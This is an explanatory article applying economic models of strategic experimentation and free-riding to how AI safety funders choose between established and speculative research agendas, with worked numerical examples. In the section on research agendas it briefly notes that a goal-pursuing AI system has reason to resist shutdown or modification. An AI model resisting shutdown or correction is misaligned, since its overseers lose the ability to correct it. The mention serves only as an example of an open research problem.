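# Strategic experimentation and free-riding on exploration among research funders

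## What is strategic experimentation, and why would research funders face it?

Strategic experimentation is the economists' term for a situation in which several decision makers each choose between a familiar option and an unfamiliar one, and can learn from each other's results. Health authorities deciding whether to try a new drug are in this position, as are oil companies considering an unexplored site. Trying the unfamiliar option takes resources, but once the results are out, everyone can use them, including those who tried nothing. Each party therefore has a reason to let another go first. If all of them reason this way, the unfamiliar option may get little or no testing, even when the group would be better off overall if it were tested.

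Research funders face much the same choice. A foundation or government programme can keep supporting a line of research with a track record, or it can fund one that nobody has tried. Researchers usually publish what they find, so a funder can often learn whether the untried line works without paying for it.

### The two-armed bandit

The theory starts with a single decision maker choosing between two slot machines. This problem is called a two-armed bandit, after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. One machine is the safe option, with a known return, and the other is the risky option, with a return that is unknown until someone tries it. Hudja and Woods (2024), in *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments*, give the example of choosing between a favourite restaurant and a newly opened one. A diner who tries the new restaurant may give up a good dinner, but going back to the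 favourite teaches them nothing about the new one. Spending on the risky option while its quality is still unknown is called exploration or, in most of the economic papers, experimentation.

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, set out what is probably the simplest version with several players. Each player has a fixed budget per unit of time and divides it between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option is either good for all players or bad for all of them. A bad one never pays anything, while a good one pays out at random moments, more often the more money goes into it, and beats the safe option on average. A single payout, called a breakthrough, therefore proves that the risky option is good, and everyone then switches to it permanently.

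Until a breakthrough comes, the players have only a belief, p, which is the probability that the risky option is good given all the results so far. Each failure lowers p. Suppose p starts at 50%, a good risky option has a 30% chance each year of producing a success worth 10, and the safe option returns 1 a year. A year without success is certain if the risky option is bad and 70% likely if it is good. After one such year, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives a new belief of 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.50), or 41%. The position after each further failure is as follows.

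| Failed trials so far | Belief that the option is good | Expected return from one more trial | Opportunity cost of that trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.50 | none |
| 1 | 41% | 1.24 | none |
| 2 | 33% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 26% | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The last column shows the opportunity cost of exploring, which is the safe return minus the risky option's expected immediate return. There is no cost at first, because the risky option has the higher expected return even for this year alone. A cost appears after two failures and grows with each further failure.

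A funder on its own may still continue. After three failures, one more trial has about an 8% chance of a breakthrough (26% times 30%), which would raise the funder's average earnings from 1 to 3 a year from then on. The expected gain is therefore about 0.15 for every later year, so two later years are enough to repay the trial's cost of 0.23. The funder stops when its belief falls to a cut-off below which the expected gain no longer covers the cost. Even a funder that has reasoned perfectly can be wrong to stop there. In the example, one that gives up after four failures will have abandoned a good option about one time in five.

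### Results as a public good

After three failures, the safe option pays better this year, so the only reason to run another trial is the information. If a second funder is going to run a trial anyway, the first can keep its money in the safe option, save 0.23, and still see the result. It would learn more in a year if both ran trials, but the second funder's trial alone supplies much of what it wants to know. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) make the general point in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* that, at beliefs just above the one where a lone player would stop exploring, a player's best reply to others who are exploring is to play safe. This is free-riding, which means holding back from exploring because others' results are available for free.

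A public good, such as street lighting, is something one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to keep anyone from using. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because those who pay for them capture only part of the benefit. Trial results are a public good if everyone can see them. In the model of Keller and colleagues, all players observe one another's choices and outcomes, so they always hold the same belief. Four failures change that belief by the same amount whether one funder ran all four trials or four funders ran one each, but in the first case one funder pays for all of them.

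Full visibility is a strong assumption for research. Successes reach journals more reliably than failures, and a funder that hears only about successes cannot lower its belief as the table describes.

The bandit problem came to economics from statistics, where Herbert Robbins gave it its modern form in 1952. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied it to a single seller who does not know the demand for a product and can learn about it only by trying out prices. Even the best policy may leave such a seller permanently ignorant, because trying prices has an opportunity cost (Loginova and Taylor, 2006, *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*). Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, extended the problem to many players who learn from each other. They identified the free-rider problem and an opposing force, the encouragement effect,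 by which a player explores more now to draw others into exploring later. Their model is hard to solve because good and bad news arrives continuously in small amounts. Keller and colleagues, whose paper circulated in 2004 and appeared in *Econometrica* in 2005, replaced this stream of news with a single decisive breakthrough and could then write the solutions down explicitly.

### Research agendas as options

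In AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, a research agenda is a line of research that a funder can support, usually one approach to making AI systems safe, with an account of why success would help. Pragmatic interpretability is a fairly established agenda. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry in a yearly catalogue of the field, describes researchers applying lightweight tools to concrete problems, such as detecting hidden goals, without trying to reverse-engineer the whole network. One such tool is the probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the network's internal activity. A funder can see within months whether a probe works on a test case. The search for a corrigible design, one that accepts shutdown or modification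 by its operators, is more speculative. A system pursuing a goal has a reason to resist both, since either could keep it from reaching the goal. Nobody knows whether a design exists that removes this reason and still works in very capable systems. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) links six agendas to this problem and 24 to the difficulty of specifying human values, though these counts don't measure spending.

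The parts of the model correspond to parts of research funding roughly as follows.

| In the model | In research funding | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Player | A foundation, a government programme, or a company that pays for its own research | Funders differ in size, expertise and aims |
| Budget per unit of time | The money a funder can allocate each year | Grants run for years, so funders cannot move money at every moment |
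| Safe option | An established agenda | Its return is better known, but hardly certain |
| Risky option | A speculative agenda | An agenda may succeed with one team and fail with another |
| Breakthrough | A result that shows the agenda works | Most results are partial evidence |
| Belief | The probability that the agenda works | Funders often disagree, even when they have read the same papers |

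In the model of Keller and colleagues, other players' trials affect a player only through what it learns from them. A health authority that hears of a cure abroad, for example, still has to buy the drug and treat its own patients before it gains anything. But a method for making AI systems safe could benefit a funder that spends nothing on it, if the companies building those systems adopt it. Funders of this kind of research may therefore hope to get both the information and the finished product from one another.

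### A pilot that either funder could pay for

A one-period example shows how the second hope can lead funders to leave work undone. Two funders are considering a pilot study of a speculative agenda. The pilot costs whoever funds it 1. It succeeds with probability 10%, and its outcome fully reveals whether the agenda works, so a second pilot would add nothing. A success benefits both funders equally, regardless of who paid.

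Suppose first that a success is worth 8 to each funder. The pilot then has an expected value of 0.8 to each, less than its cost, so neither pays. Together they would get an expected 1.6 for a cost of 1, so as a group they should run it. Each funder counts only its own share of the benefit and would refuse even if it knew the other would never pay, so they are not waiting for each other. With five funders, the pilot would be worth 4 to the group but still only 0.8 to each, so no single funder would have a reason to pay for it.

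Now suppose a success is worth 15 to each funder. The pilot's expected value to each is then 1.5, so a funder on its own would pay for it. When there are two funders, one that pays nets 0.5 whatever the other does. One that holds back gets 1.5 if the other pays and nothing if the other does not. Each wants the pilot to happen but would prefer the other to pay for it. Diekmann (1985) gave this type of game its name in *Volunteer's Dilemma*.

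The game has two stable outcomes in which one funder pays and the other does not, but nothing determines which funder pays. If the two are alike and do not talk, the natural prediction is the symmetric equilibrium, in which both pay with the same probability q and neither can gain by changing. Each must then expect the same gain from paying as from holding back, so q × 1.5 = 0.5, and q is 1/3. Neither pays 44% of the time (2/3 × 2/3), and both pay 11% of the time, which wastes one of the pilots. Together, the two funders expect a net gain of 1.0, half of the 2.0 they would have if exactly one of them paid.

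With more funders, it is more likely that nobody pays for the pilot. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) gives the general formulas. If c is the cost as a fraction of the benefit to each player (here 1/1.5, or 2/3) and n is the number of players, each pays with probability 1 − c^(1/(n−1)), and nobody pays with probability c^(n/(n−1)). With five funders, each pays a little under 10% of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to about 60%, even though the pilot is worth 7.5 to the group, compared with 3 when there were two funders.

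These figures are a benchmark for players who care only about their own net gain, and real groups often do better. Guha notes that in experiments, contrary to the formula, someone almost always volunteers in large groups. One likely reason is that some people like to be the one who acts. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, put people in groups where any one member could give up a small sum to help another who had missed out on a ten-dollar bonus. When helping cost $1 and was anonymous, they estimated that 22% of participants wanted to be the donor even if others would step in. The share was 36% when the donor would be named to the room, and 15% when helping cost $4 and was anonymous. At 22%, a group of five potential donors would include at least one such person about 71% of the time. Foundations deciding on grants are in a very different position from participants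 in a ten-dollar lab experiment, but some funders take pride in having backed a field early, and the benchmark leaves that out.

### Two kinds of waiting

In the example of the pilot worth 15, each funder is waiting for another to pay. Nobody knows whether the agenda works, but the funders agree on what the pilot is worth and only need to settle who pays for it. Funders can also wait for each other when there is hardly any uncertainty, such as when they all want a shared set of safety tests but none has offered to maintain it.

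Waiting for results, by contrast, cannot occur in a single period, because it requires a later date at which to act on what one has learned. The funder in the earlier table, looking at an agenda after three failures, does not know whether it wants to fund the agenda. It holds back because it may find out from someone else's trial. If that trial succeeds, the funder will put in its own money, and if it fails, the funder will be less interested than before.

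Waiting for another funder's results and waiting for another funder to pay look alike from outside, because in both cases several funders profess an interest in an agenda that still has no money. But a funder waiting for results responds to evidence, good or bad, while one waiting for a payer responds to news about other funders' budgets. It feels less pressure to pay when another funder commits, and may step in if it learns that nobody else will. An agreement about whose turn it is to pay would solve this second problem. It would do less for the first, because a funder might accept its turn and then see little reason to continue once early failures had made it less confident in the agenda and others were still exploring.

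Both can be present at once. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe a model by Alessandro Bonatti and Hörner in which collaborators work on a common project, each bears the cost of its own effort, and the first breakthrough ends the game and gives everyone the same payoff. The players hope that someone else will do the work, and they grow more pessimistic as time passes without success. Their effort shrinks over time, though they never quite abandon the project. Safety research whose benefits reach everyone looks more like this model than like the drug trials.

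An unfunded research agenda is weak evidence of either kind of waiting. Funders may simply think it is unlikely to succeed, and would decline it even if there were no other funders. Some waiting also avoids waste. Only one conclusive pilot is needed, so once one funder has paid for it, the others do better to see the result before spending their own money.

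## How far does exploration fall short when every result is public?

Free-riding can lead funders to give up on a risky agenda too early, and to explore it too slowly while they still have hope for it. We can calculate both effects using the model of Keller and colleagues. In the example used throughout this section, five identical funders face an untried agenda that they think has a 25% chance of being good. Acting separately, they explore it about a third as much as they should, and they abandon a good agenda half the time instead of about one time in seven.

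### How fast the belief falls

Each funder has one unit of budget a year, which returns s = 1 in the safe option and an average of g = 3 in a good risky one, as in the earlier table. The breakthrough rate λ is 0.2 per funder-year (one funder's whole budget for one year), so a good agenda takes five funder-years, on average, to produce its first success. The funders discount future returns at a rate r of 10% a year. Much of what follows depends on the ratio μ = r/λ, here 0.5, which compares the funders' impatience with how quickly a good agenda produces a success.

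Write K for total exploration, meaning the number of budgets going into the risky option at a given moment. Over a short time dt, a good option fails to produce a breakthrough with probability 1 − Kλdt, and a bad one is certain to fail. Bayes' rule then gives the change in the belief as long as nothing happens:

dp = −Kλp(1 − p)dt

The belief falls faster when funders spend more, because a lack of success from five funders is stronger evidence than a lack of success from one. It falls slowly when p is near 0 or 1, where the funders are already fairly sure.

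The same rule is easier to use in terms of odds. A belief of 25% means odds of 3 to 1 against the agenda. Each funder-year without a breakthrough multiplies the odds against by e^0.2, or about 1.22, so after one such year they are 3.7 to 1 and the belief is 21%. If all five funders put in everything for a year and found nothing, the odds would be 8.2 to 1 and the belief 11%. The exploration needed to move from one belief to another is therefore

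amount = (1/λ) × ln(final odds against / initial odds against)

This formula does not include the number of funders or the time they take. Keller and colleagues use it to separate the amount of exploration, which depends only on where the funders start and stop, from its intensity, which is K.

### Where one funder stops, and where five should

The risky option's expected return, 3p, equals the safe return of 1 when the belief p is 1/3. Below that belief, a funder who explores gives up an expected 1 − 3p a year. A lone funder still keeps exploring for a while, because a breakthrough would bring an extra 2 a year, which is worth 20 today at a 10% discount rate.

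Consider the funder at the last belief at which it is willing to explore. A little more exploration costs s − gp per funder-year and brings a breakthrough at a rate of λp. If no breakthrough comes, the funder stops and goes back to the safe return, so nothing else enters the calculation. At the cut-off, cost and benefit are equal:

s − gp = λp(g − s)/r

With the example's numbers this is 1 − 3p = 4p, so the cut-off is 1/7, or about 14%.

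Now let N funders cooperate, choosing whatever maximises their joint return. The cost of a funder-year is the same as before, but a breakthrough now raises the earnings of all N, so the right-hand side is N times as large. For five funders, 1 − 3p = 20p and the cut-off is 1/23, or about 4%. Solving the general equation gives the formula of Keller and colleagues for the cooperative cut-off, written here as p(N):

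p(N) = μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs)

The lone funder's cut-off is p(1). Cooperating funders should all put their whole budgets into the risky option above p(N) and nothing into it below p(N). A moderate pace is never better, because if the group gains from one more funder-year of exploration, it gains more by getting the result sooner.

The odds against the agenda being good start at 3 to 1. It takes 3.5 funder-years without a breakthrough to raise them to 6 to 1, a belief of 1/7. Raising them to 22 to 1, a belief of 1/23, takes 10.0 funder-years in all, which five funders can complete in two years. The probability that a good agenda produces no breakthrough during a given amount of exploration is the initial odds against it divided by the final odds. Stopping at 1/7 therefore means abandoning a good agenda 50% of the time (3/6), and stopping at 1/23 means abandoning it 14% of the time (3/22).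 Even funders who cooperate perfectly will sometimes abandon a good agenda, because at some point further trials cost the group more than they are worth.

### Why separate funders stop early

Suppose the five funders have reached a belief of 1/23 and one of them is deciding whether to continue. Another funder-year would cost it 0.87 in lost safe returns. The chance of a breakthrough is a little under 0.9%, and a breakthrough is worth 20 to each funder, so the expected benefit is 0.17 to each and 0.87 to the group. The funder pays the whole cost but gets only a fifth of the benefit. With N funders, the private benefit of one more trial falls to 1/N of its cost as the belief approaches the efficient cut-off. No funder that counts only its own returns will keep exploring until the belief reaches that cut-off, and Keller and colleagues use this to prove that every Markov equilibrium of the game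 is inefficient.

Between 1/7 and 1/23, each of the five would like the others to explore, but none would pay for exploration even if it were the only funder. The two funders in the earlier pilot example were in the same position when a success was worth 8 to each, because the pilot cost 1 and its expected value to each was only 0.8. The funders are not waiting for one another in either case.

More surprisingly, the presence of other funders does not keep exploration going below 1/7. The encouragement effect described by Bolton and Harris, in which a funder explores a little more to draw the others back in, does not arise here. It requires that exploring now makes the others more likely to explore later, and that their later exploration is useful to the funder that went first. In this model only a breakthrough can bring the others back, and after a breakthrough the first funder already knows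 that the agenda is good and has nothing left to learn from anyone.

The shortfall does not depend on all funders behaving alike, or on the details of how they time their moves. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, analyse a version in which two players take turns to choose and each choice is a whole trial. When results are public, the two players together run as many trials on an option that yields no success as one player would run alone. This total is the same in every Nash equilibrium (any set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone), although who runs the trials and when can vary. A player may hold back even before that total is reached. Suppose the belief is high enough for exactly one more trial and it is your turn. If you pass, the belief does not change, so the other player will run the trial, and you see the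 result without running the trial yourself.

In continuous time, however, funders who take ever shorter turns or react to one another's past behaviour can get closer to the efficient amount of exploration, as the next section explains. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019) examines how much of the inefficiency comes from assuming that strategies depend only on the belief.

### How slowly five funders explore

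A lone funder would explore with its whole budget at any belief above 1/7. Five identical funders cannot all do so at beliefs just above 1/7, because each would rather learn from the other four's results than explore. They also cannot all choose not to explore, because each would then prefer to explore. Keller and colleagues show that there is exactly one symmetric Markov equilibrium. In it, each funder splits its budget at these beliefs, putting just enough into the risky option to leave the others indifferent between exploring and not exploring.

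That condition determines the split. A funder that is indifferent can be treated as if it put everything into the safe option, so whatever it expects to earn above s must come from the others' exploration. Each unit of their exploration is worth as much to it as exploring would cost, since otherwise it would not be indifferent. Its expected gain over the safe return therefore equals the others' total exploration times the opportunity cost, s − gp. If W is the funder's expected return and k the share of its budget that it explores with, then

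k = (W − s) / ((N − 1)(s − gp))

To find W, Keller and colleagues start at p(1), where the gain from exploring is zero, and work upwards, keeping the funder indifferent at every belief. With Ω for the odds against at the current belief and Ω₁ for the odds against at p(1), their solution can be written as

W = s + μs[Ω₁ − (1 − p)(Ω₁ + 1) − (1 − p) ln(Ω₁/Ω)]

At the starting belief of 25%, Ω is 3 and Ω₁ is 6. The bracket comes to 6 − 5.25 − 0.52, or 0.23, and W is 1.115. The opportunity cost is 0.25, so the other four funders must be exploring with 0.115/0.25, or 0.46 of a budget between them. That is 11.5% of a budget each. (The share and the gain are both 0.115 only because 4 × 0.25 happens to be 1.)

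The five funders together then put 0.58 of a budget into the agenda, whereas one funder alone would put in 1.0, so exploration is slower with five funders than with one. The table gives the same calculation for other beliefs.

| Belief | Opportunity cost per funder-year | Share each of five funders explores with | Total for the five | One funder alone | Efficient total for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
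| 30% | 0.10 | 55% | 2.74 | 1 | 5 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 11.5% | 0.58 | 1 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 2.4% | 0.12 | 1 | 5 |
| 16% | 0.52 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 1 | 5 |
| 14% (just below 1/7) | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The five funders explore with their full budgets only when the belief is above about 31%, where the opportunity cost is very small. They still explore faster than a lone funder until the belief falls to about 27%, then slow down sharply. They take about six years to bring the belief from 25% to 20%, which a lone funder would do in under a year and a half. After ten years they have completed 1.8 funder-years of exploration, about half of the 3.5 they will eventually do.

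The funders never completely stop exploring. Keller and colleagues prove that in this equilibrium, the funders' belief that the agenda is good approaches 1/7 but never reaches it, because the rate of exploration shrinks faster than the remaining distance. They compare this to a joint research paper on which each co-author does less and less work but nobody formally withdraws. The 50% chance of missing a good agenda therefore applies only in the very long run. After ten years, about 70% of good agendas would still be undiscovered. All five funders would still be supporting the agenda at that point, each with a token amount of money.

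In this example, a funder working alone expects a discounted average payoff of 1.104 a year, compared with 1 from the safe option. With five funders, each expects 1.115 in equilibrium and would expect 1.309 if all five cooperated. Having four partners therefore raises a funder's expected payoff by about 0.01 a year without cooperation and about 0.2 with it. Free-riding eliminates nearly all of the benefit that the group could have had from sharing results.

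### More funders

In the symmetric equilibrium, exploration stops at p(1) however many funders there are. But the efficient amount of exploration grows with each added funder, because that funder would also profit from a breakthrough. The next table changes only N in the example.

| Number of funders | Efficient cut-off | Efficient amount (funder-years) | Good agendas abandoned if efficient | Amount in equilibrium | Total exploration at the start, in equilibrium |
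|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 3.5 | 50% | 3.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 6.0 | 30% | 3.5 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 4.3% | 10.0 | 14% | 3.5 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 2.3% | 13.2 | 7% | 3.5 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 16.5 | 4% | 3.5 | 0.48 |

In every row, funders abandon good agendas 50% of the time in equilibrium. The last column falls towards 0.46 because the other funders' combined rate of exploration must equal 0.46, however many there are, for any one funder to be indifferent. This also keeps a funder's expected return at 1.115, whether it has one partner or nineteen. Adding the second funder causes most of the loss in speed relative to what could be achieved, since two cooperating funders would explore at a rate of 2.0 and two separate ones explore at 0.92.

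In all these cases, separate funders abandon good agendas more often than cooperating funders would, by a factor of (N + μ)/(1 + μ), which is the odds against at p(N) divided by the odds against at p(1). For five funders with μ of 0.5, the factor is 5.5/1.5, or 3.7. It doesn't depend on the safe option's payoff, the risky option's potential payoff, or the starting belief, provided that belief is above p(1). Funders who start out more optimistic explore more and have more to gain from exploring efficiently, but the ratio between the two risks of abandoning a good agenda stays the same.

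The factor is not a useful guide for beliefs between p(N) and p(1), because separate funders never start exploring in that range. If the five funders had started with a belief of 10% instead of 25%, they would not have explored at all. Efficient exploration would have taken 4.5 funder-years and found a good agenda 59% of the time. By this measure, free-riding does the most harm to agendas that seem unlikely to succeed from the start.

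### Less time

Impatience affects the results through μ. A higher discount rate makes the distant rewards of a breakthrough less valuable, so both cut-offs rise and both amounts fall. These are the figures for five funders starting at 25%:

| Discount rate | Cut-off in equilibrium | Efficient cut-off | Amount in equilibrium (funder-years) | Efficient amount | Good agendas abandoned in equilibrium | Good agendas abandoned if efficient |
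|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 6.0 | 13.2 | 30% | 7% |
| 10% | 14.3% | 4.3% | 3.5 | 10.0 | 50% | 14% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 7.7% | 1.4 | 6.9 | 75% | 25% |
| 40% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 0 | 4.2 | 100% | 43% |

Patience does not eliminate free-riding. As funders become more patient, μ approaches zero and the factor (N + μ)/(1 + μ) approaches N, its highest value. Very patient funders rarely abandon a good agenda, but five of them do so nearly five times as often as they would if they cooperated. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019), even players who do not discount the future at all free-ride on one another's information.

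As the discount rate rises toward the other end of the table, funders deciding separately stop exploring long before joint exploration stops being worthwhile. At a rate of 40%, no funder in the example would explore the agenda separately, but five funders acting as one should still spend 4.2 funder-years on it, which they could do in about ten months.

Some AI safety funders have reason to be this impatient, because they expect powerful AI systems to end the period in which research can help. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, leaders of AI companies have given dates as early as mid-2027 for the full automation of AI research. Suppose a funder thinks such systems will arrive at a constant rate of 0.3 a year, which gives an even chance of arrival within about two years and four months. Suppose it also thinks neither option will return anything afterwards.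 It should then add 0.3 to its ordinary discount rate of 0.1, for a total of 0.4, which puts it in the last row.

Much depends on that assumption about what happens afterwards. A safety method might be worth most when powerful AI arrives, in which case an early arrival is a reason to hurry. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder that aims to be well prepared on that date, whenever it comes. In the model, if making AI safe is relatively easy, the funder should spend about 25% of its capital a year when the median arrival date is 2030, and about 15% when it is 2050. A higher discount rate also makes it spend faster. However, this funder chooses between spending and saving, while the funders in the bandit model have fixed budgets and choose between an established agenda and an untried one. Both results can hold, because a funder in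 a hurry may spend more each year and put less of it into anything unproven.

*We need unhobbled donors*, an essay addressed to people who give to AI safety, starts from an "extremely high" discount rate but recommends giving now, particularly to risky new projects. It argues partly that opportunities expire, since political windows close and new organisations need years to build a reputation. In the bandit model, the risky option is still available next year on the same terms, so waiting loses only time. If an agenda has to start this year or not at all, a funder cannot count on watching somebody else try it first and joining later, so the incentive to hold back is weaker than in the table.

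The cut-offs also depend on whether AI speeds up the research. Because r affects them only through μ, a fourfold rise in the breakthrough rate cancels a fourfold rise in the discount rate. With r at 0.4, λ at 0.8 and the return g unchanged, the cut-offs go back to 1/7 and 1/23. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues along similar lines that AI systems may be able to finish slow theoretical work that people have only begun, and will be easier to direct if a research agenda already exists in outline. A commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, replied that short timelines probably still make such work ten times less useful, given what else researchers could be doing and the risk that the theory points the wrong way. A cut of that size would lower g in the example from 3 to 0.3, which is below the safe return, so neither one funder nor five should explore.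 The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a half-finished agenda is worth, which coordination among funders cannot settle.

A constant rate is a simplification. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* compares scenarios in which AI research is automated in 2027 with ones in which this happens as late as 2045. A funder that takes both seriously is impatient now but will become more patient if the early dates pass without automation. In a few years, it might reasonably begin exploring an agenda that it turns down today, even with no new evidence about the agenda itself.

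### What the example takes for granted

The funders in the example are identical, but real ones differ greatly in size. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven, of which the largest, Coefficient Giving, gave about $400 million in 2025 and the next largest, Longview Philanthropy, gave about $60 million. If a funder as large as Coefficient Giving would move a correspondingly large budget to the agenda after a breakthrough, it captures more than an equal share of the benefit and so has more reason to explore. Differences in skill seem to matter less for the total amount of exploration. *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players* (Das, Klein and Schmid, 2019) finds that in a two-player game where one player is better at exploring, all Markov equilibria have the same amount of exploration, though some reach it faster.

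Every result is also public at once, so a funder can learn from others' experiments without paying for its own. Renault and colleagues show that secrecy can improve matters, even though it deprives everyone of information. The reasons belong with the question of whether sharing results raises or lowers exploration.

The most extreme finding, that extra funders add nothing to the total amount explored, depends on the assumption that a single breakthrough is decisive. If good news comes in small pieces, as in Bolton and Harris's model, a promising result can bring in other funders while there is still something to learn, and exploration continues somewhat below the lone funder's cut-off. The same happens when the decisive event is a failure. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe a version in which a bad option eventually causes a costly breakdown, so each month without one makes the funders more confident.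 A funder who explores just below the cut-off can then raise confidence enough for others to join. A safety method that researchers test by trying to break it is closer to this case than to the drug that suddenly cures a patient. Free-riding still leaves exploration too low in both versions, but by less than the five-funder example suggests.

Finally, each funder cares only about the returns on its own budget. A later section shows how the cut-offs change when funders also benefit from successes that others pay for.

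## Can funders overcome free-riding without an outside authority?

Funders that care only about their own returns can sometimes explore more than the five in the last section did. One may explore to encourage the others to resume, they may take turns, or they may threaten to stop exploring if any of them holds back. How much each approach achieves depends mainly on how evidence about the agenda arrives. If it comes in small pieces that raise and lower funders' belief in the agenda, all three can extend exploration. If a single breakthrough settles the question, funders no longer explore to encourage each other, while taking turns and making threats speed up exploration but extend it very little.

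### Exploring to bring others back

In the model of Bolton and Harris, the risky option pays a continuous stream of returns that varies randomly around a fixed average. The average is above the safe return if the option is good and below it if the option is bad, but the noise hides which it is. A funder faces a similar problem when it reads monthly progress reports from a research team. Any one month's result may be luck, so the funder's belief that the project is good rises only a little after a strong month and falls only a little after a weak one. The speed of learning depends on the squared difference between the good and bad averages, divided by the variance of the noise, so doubling the difference makes learning four times as fast.

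Suppose the belief has fallen to the point where a lone funder would stop, but one of several funders continues for another month. If the month goes well, the belief rises and the others resume funding. The funder that continued then learns more about the agenda from their trials than it could have learned alone. A good month is therefore worth more to it than to a lone funder, while the cost of exploring is the same. Because of this encouragement effect, it is willing to continue at lower beliefs than a lone funder would.

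The five-funder example had no encouragement effect, because the others return only after a breakthrough, when the pioneer has nothing left to learn from them. Patience can also remove the effect, as it does in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, where players do not discount the future. A funder encourages others in order to get their information sooner, and a funder that does not mind waiting gains nothing from that.

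Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, restore the effect by changing one assumption of the decisive-breakthrough model. In their version, a bad option also produces successes, but less often, so a success is evidence that an option is good but not proof. In *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, Hörner, Klein and Rady give numbers for a case with five funders. With time rescaled so that funders discount at 10% a year, the safe option returns 1 a year and each success is worth 15. A good agenda produces a success every ten funder-years on average, and a bad one every fifty. A success therefore multiplies the odds that the agenda is good by five, which would raise a belief of 45% to 80%. All five funders then explore with their full budgets, and the other four's results help the funder that had the first success learn whether the agenda is good.

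In a Markov equilibrium, each player's choice depends only on the current belief, not on who did what before. Keller and Rady prove that in every such equilibrium of this model, at least one player explores below the lone player's cut-off. Bolton and Harris had shown this only for the equilibrium in which all players behave alike.

The proof starts by supposing that all the funders stop exploring at the same belief as a lone funder would. At that belief, a lone funder is indifferent, because the cost of a little more exploration equals the chance of a success times the value of one. A funder with partners faces the same cost and the same chance, but a success is worth more to it because its partners would then explore as well. It would therefore want to continue, so the funders cannot all be content to stop there.

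The effect may be very small, however. A lone funder stops exploring at a belief of 45.5%, and funders in the five-player symmetric equilibrium stop at 45.0%. Efficient exploration would continue to 27.0%, so encouragement closes only about 3% of the gap between the lone funder's cut-off and the efficient one. At a belief of 80%, a funder would explore with or without partners, and it has fairly little left to learn from them. Its expected return after a success is about 1.29 a year with four partners and 1.27 with none.

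Adding funders strengthens both encouragement and the temptation to free-ride. In Bolton and Harris's model, the temptation outweighs the encouragement. As the number of funders grows, the share of its budget that each spends on exploring falls towards zero at every belief where exploring has an opportunity cost.

### When there is always something new to find

All of these models have one untried option, and the most anyone can gain is to learn that it is good. *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) replaces it with an endless series of technologies that players discover in order. Quality rises or falls by a random amount from each technology to the next, perhaps with an overall trend. Players divide their budgets between exploring, which earns nothing in itself, and using the best technology that any player has found so far.

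The players' decision depends on the gap between the best technology and the latest one. After a run of disappointments the gap is wide, and the players would need a long run of good results to find anything better than what they have. If the gap gets wide enough, they stop exploring. Li shows that in every Markov equilibrium, at least one player continues past the gap at which a lone player would stop. No player can free-ride all the time, either, because one that did would gain by exploring a little when the others stopped, as a good result could bring them back.

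In this model, partners speed up learning, and a larger group also goes further along the series and ends up with better technologies. Li calls the second benefit the innovation effect, and it gives each member another reason to explore. The innovation effect and encouragement reinforce each other. Together they can outweigh free-riding, so that as the group grows, its members still explore with their full budgets after longer runs of disappointing results.

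Funders can overcome free-riding without an outside authority only under fairly special conditions. The players must be patient enough, and the payoff from the newest technology must rise on average as exploration proceeds. The group must also be so large that if everyone explored, payoffs would grow at nearly the rate at which the players discount the future. If the players are too impatient or the average payoff does not rise, free-riding prevails in large groups. Adding a player then makes the others explore so much less that total exploration falls and nobody's payoff improves.

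Li assumes that payoffs rise exponentially with quality, and suspects that encouragement could not overcome free-riding if payoffs rose more slowly. A research agenda is closer to this model than to a single yes-or-no question if each tool is the starting point for the next, as may be true of interpretability. But to fit the model, its returns would also have to compound, and a field can make steady progress without compounding returns.

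### Taking turns

In the symmetric equilibrium of the last section, five funders each explored with a small share of their budgets. They could instead explore one at a time. They can take turns even in a Markov equilibrium, because the belief falls steadily until there is a breakthrough, so its level can determine whose turn it is. One funder might explore while the belief is between 25% and 22%, another between 22% and 19%, and so on.

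In the simplest division of labour, each funder would follow a cut-off, with some dropping out early and others continuing. With the payoffs of the earlier example and a starting belief of 30%, two funders would both explore at first. Funder B would then drop out, and funder A would continue alone until the belief reached 1/7, where a lone funder would stop.

Keller and colleagues prove that no Markov equilibrium has every player exploring until its confidence falls to a fixed cutoff and then stopping for good. Suppose B is due to stop before A. Shortly before that point, B expects to free-ride soon, and further failures hurt it relatively little because they bring the free ride closer. A expects to pay for all the exploration itself, so failures hurt it more, and it wants to stop first. Once A stops, B is willing to explore alone for a while. The two must swap roles at least once before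 exploration ends.

In the most unequal equilibrium, the two funders swap roles exactly once. With these payoffs, both explore until the belief falls to 27.9%. B then explores alone until it reaches 25.7%, and A explores alone from there down to 1/7 (about 14.3%). A pays for 3.9 funder-years of exploration and B for 0.8.

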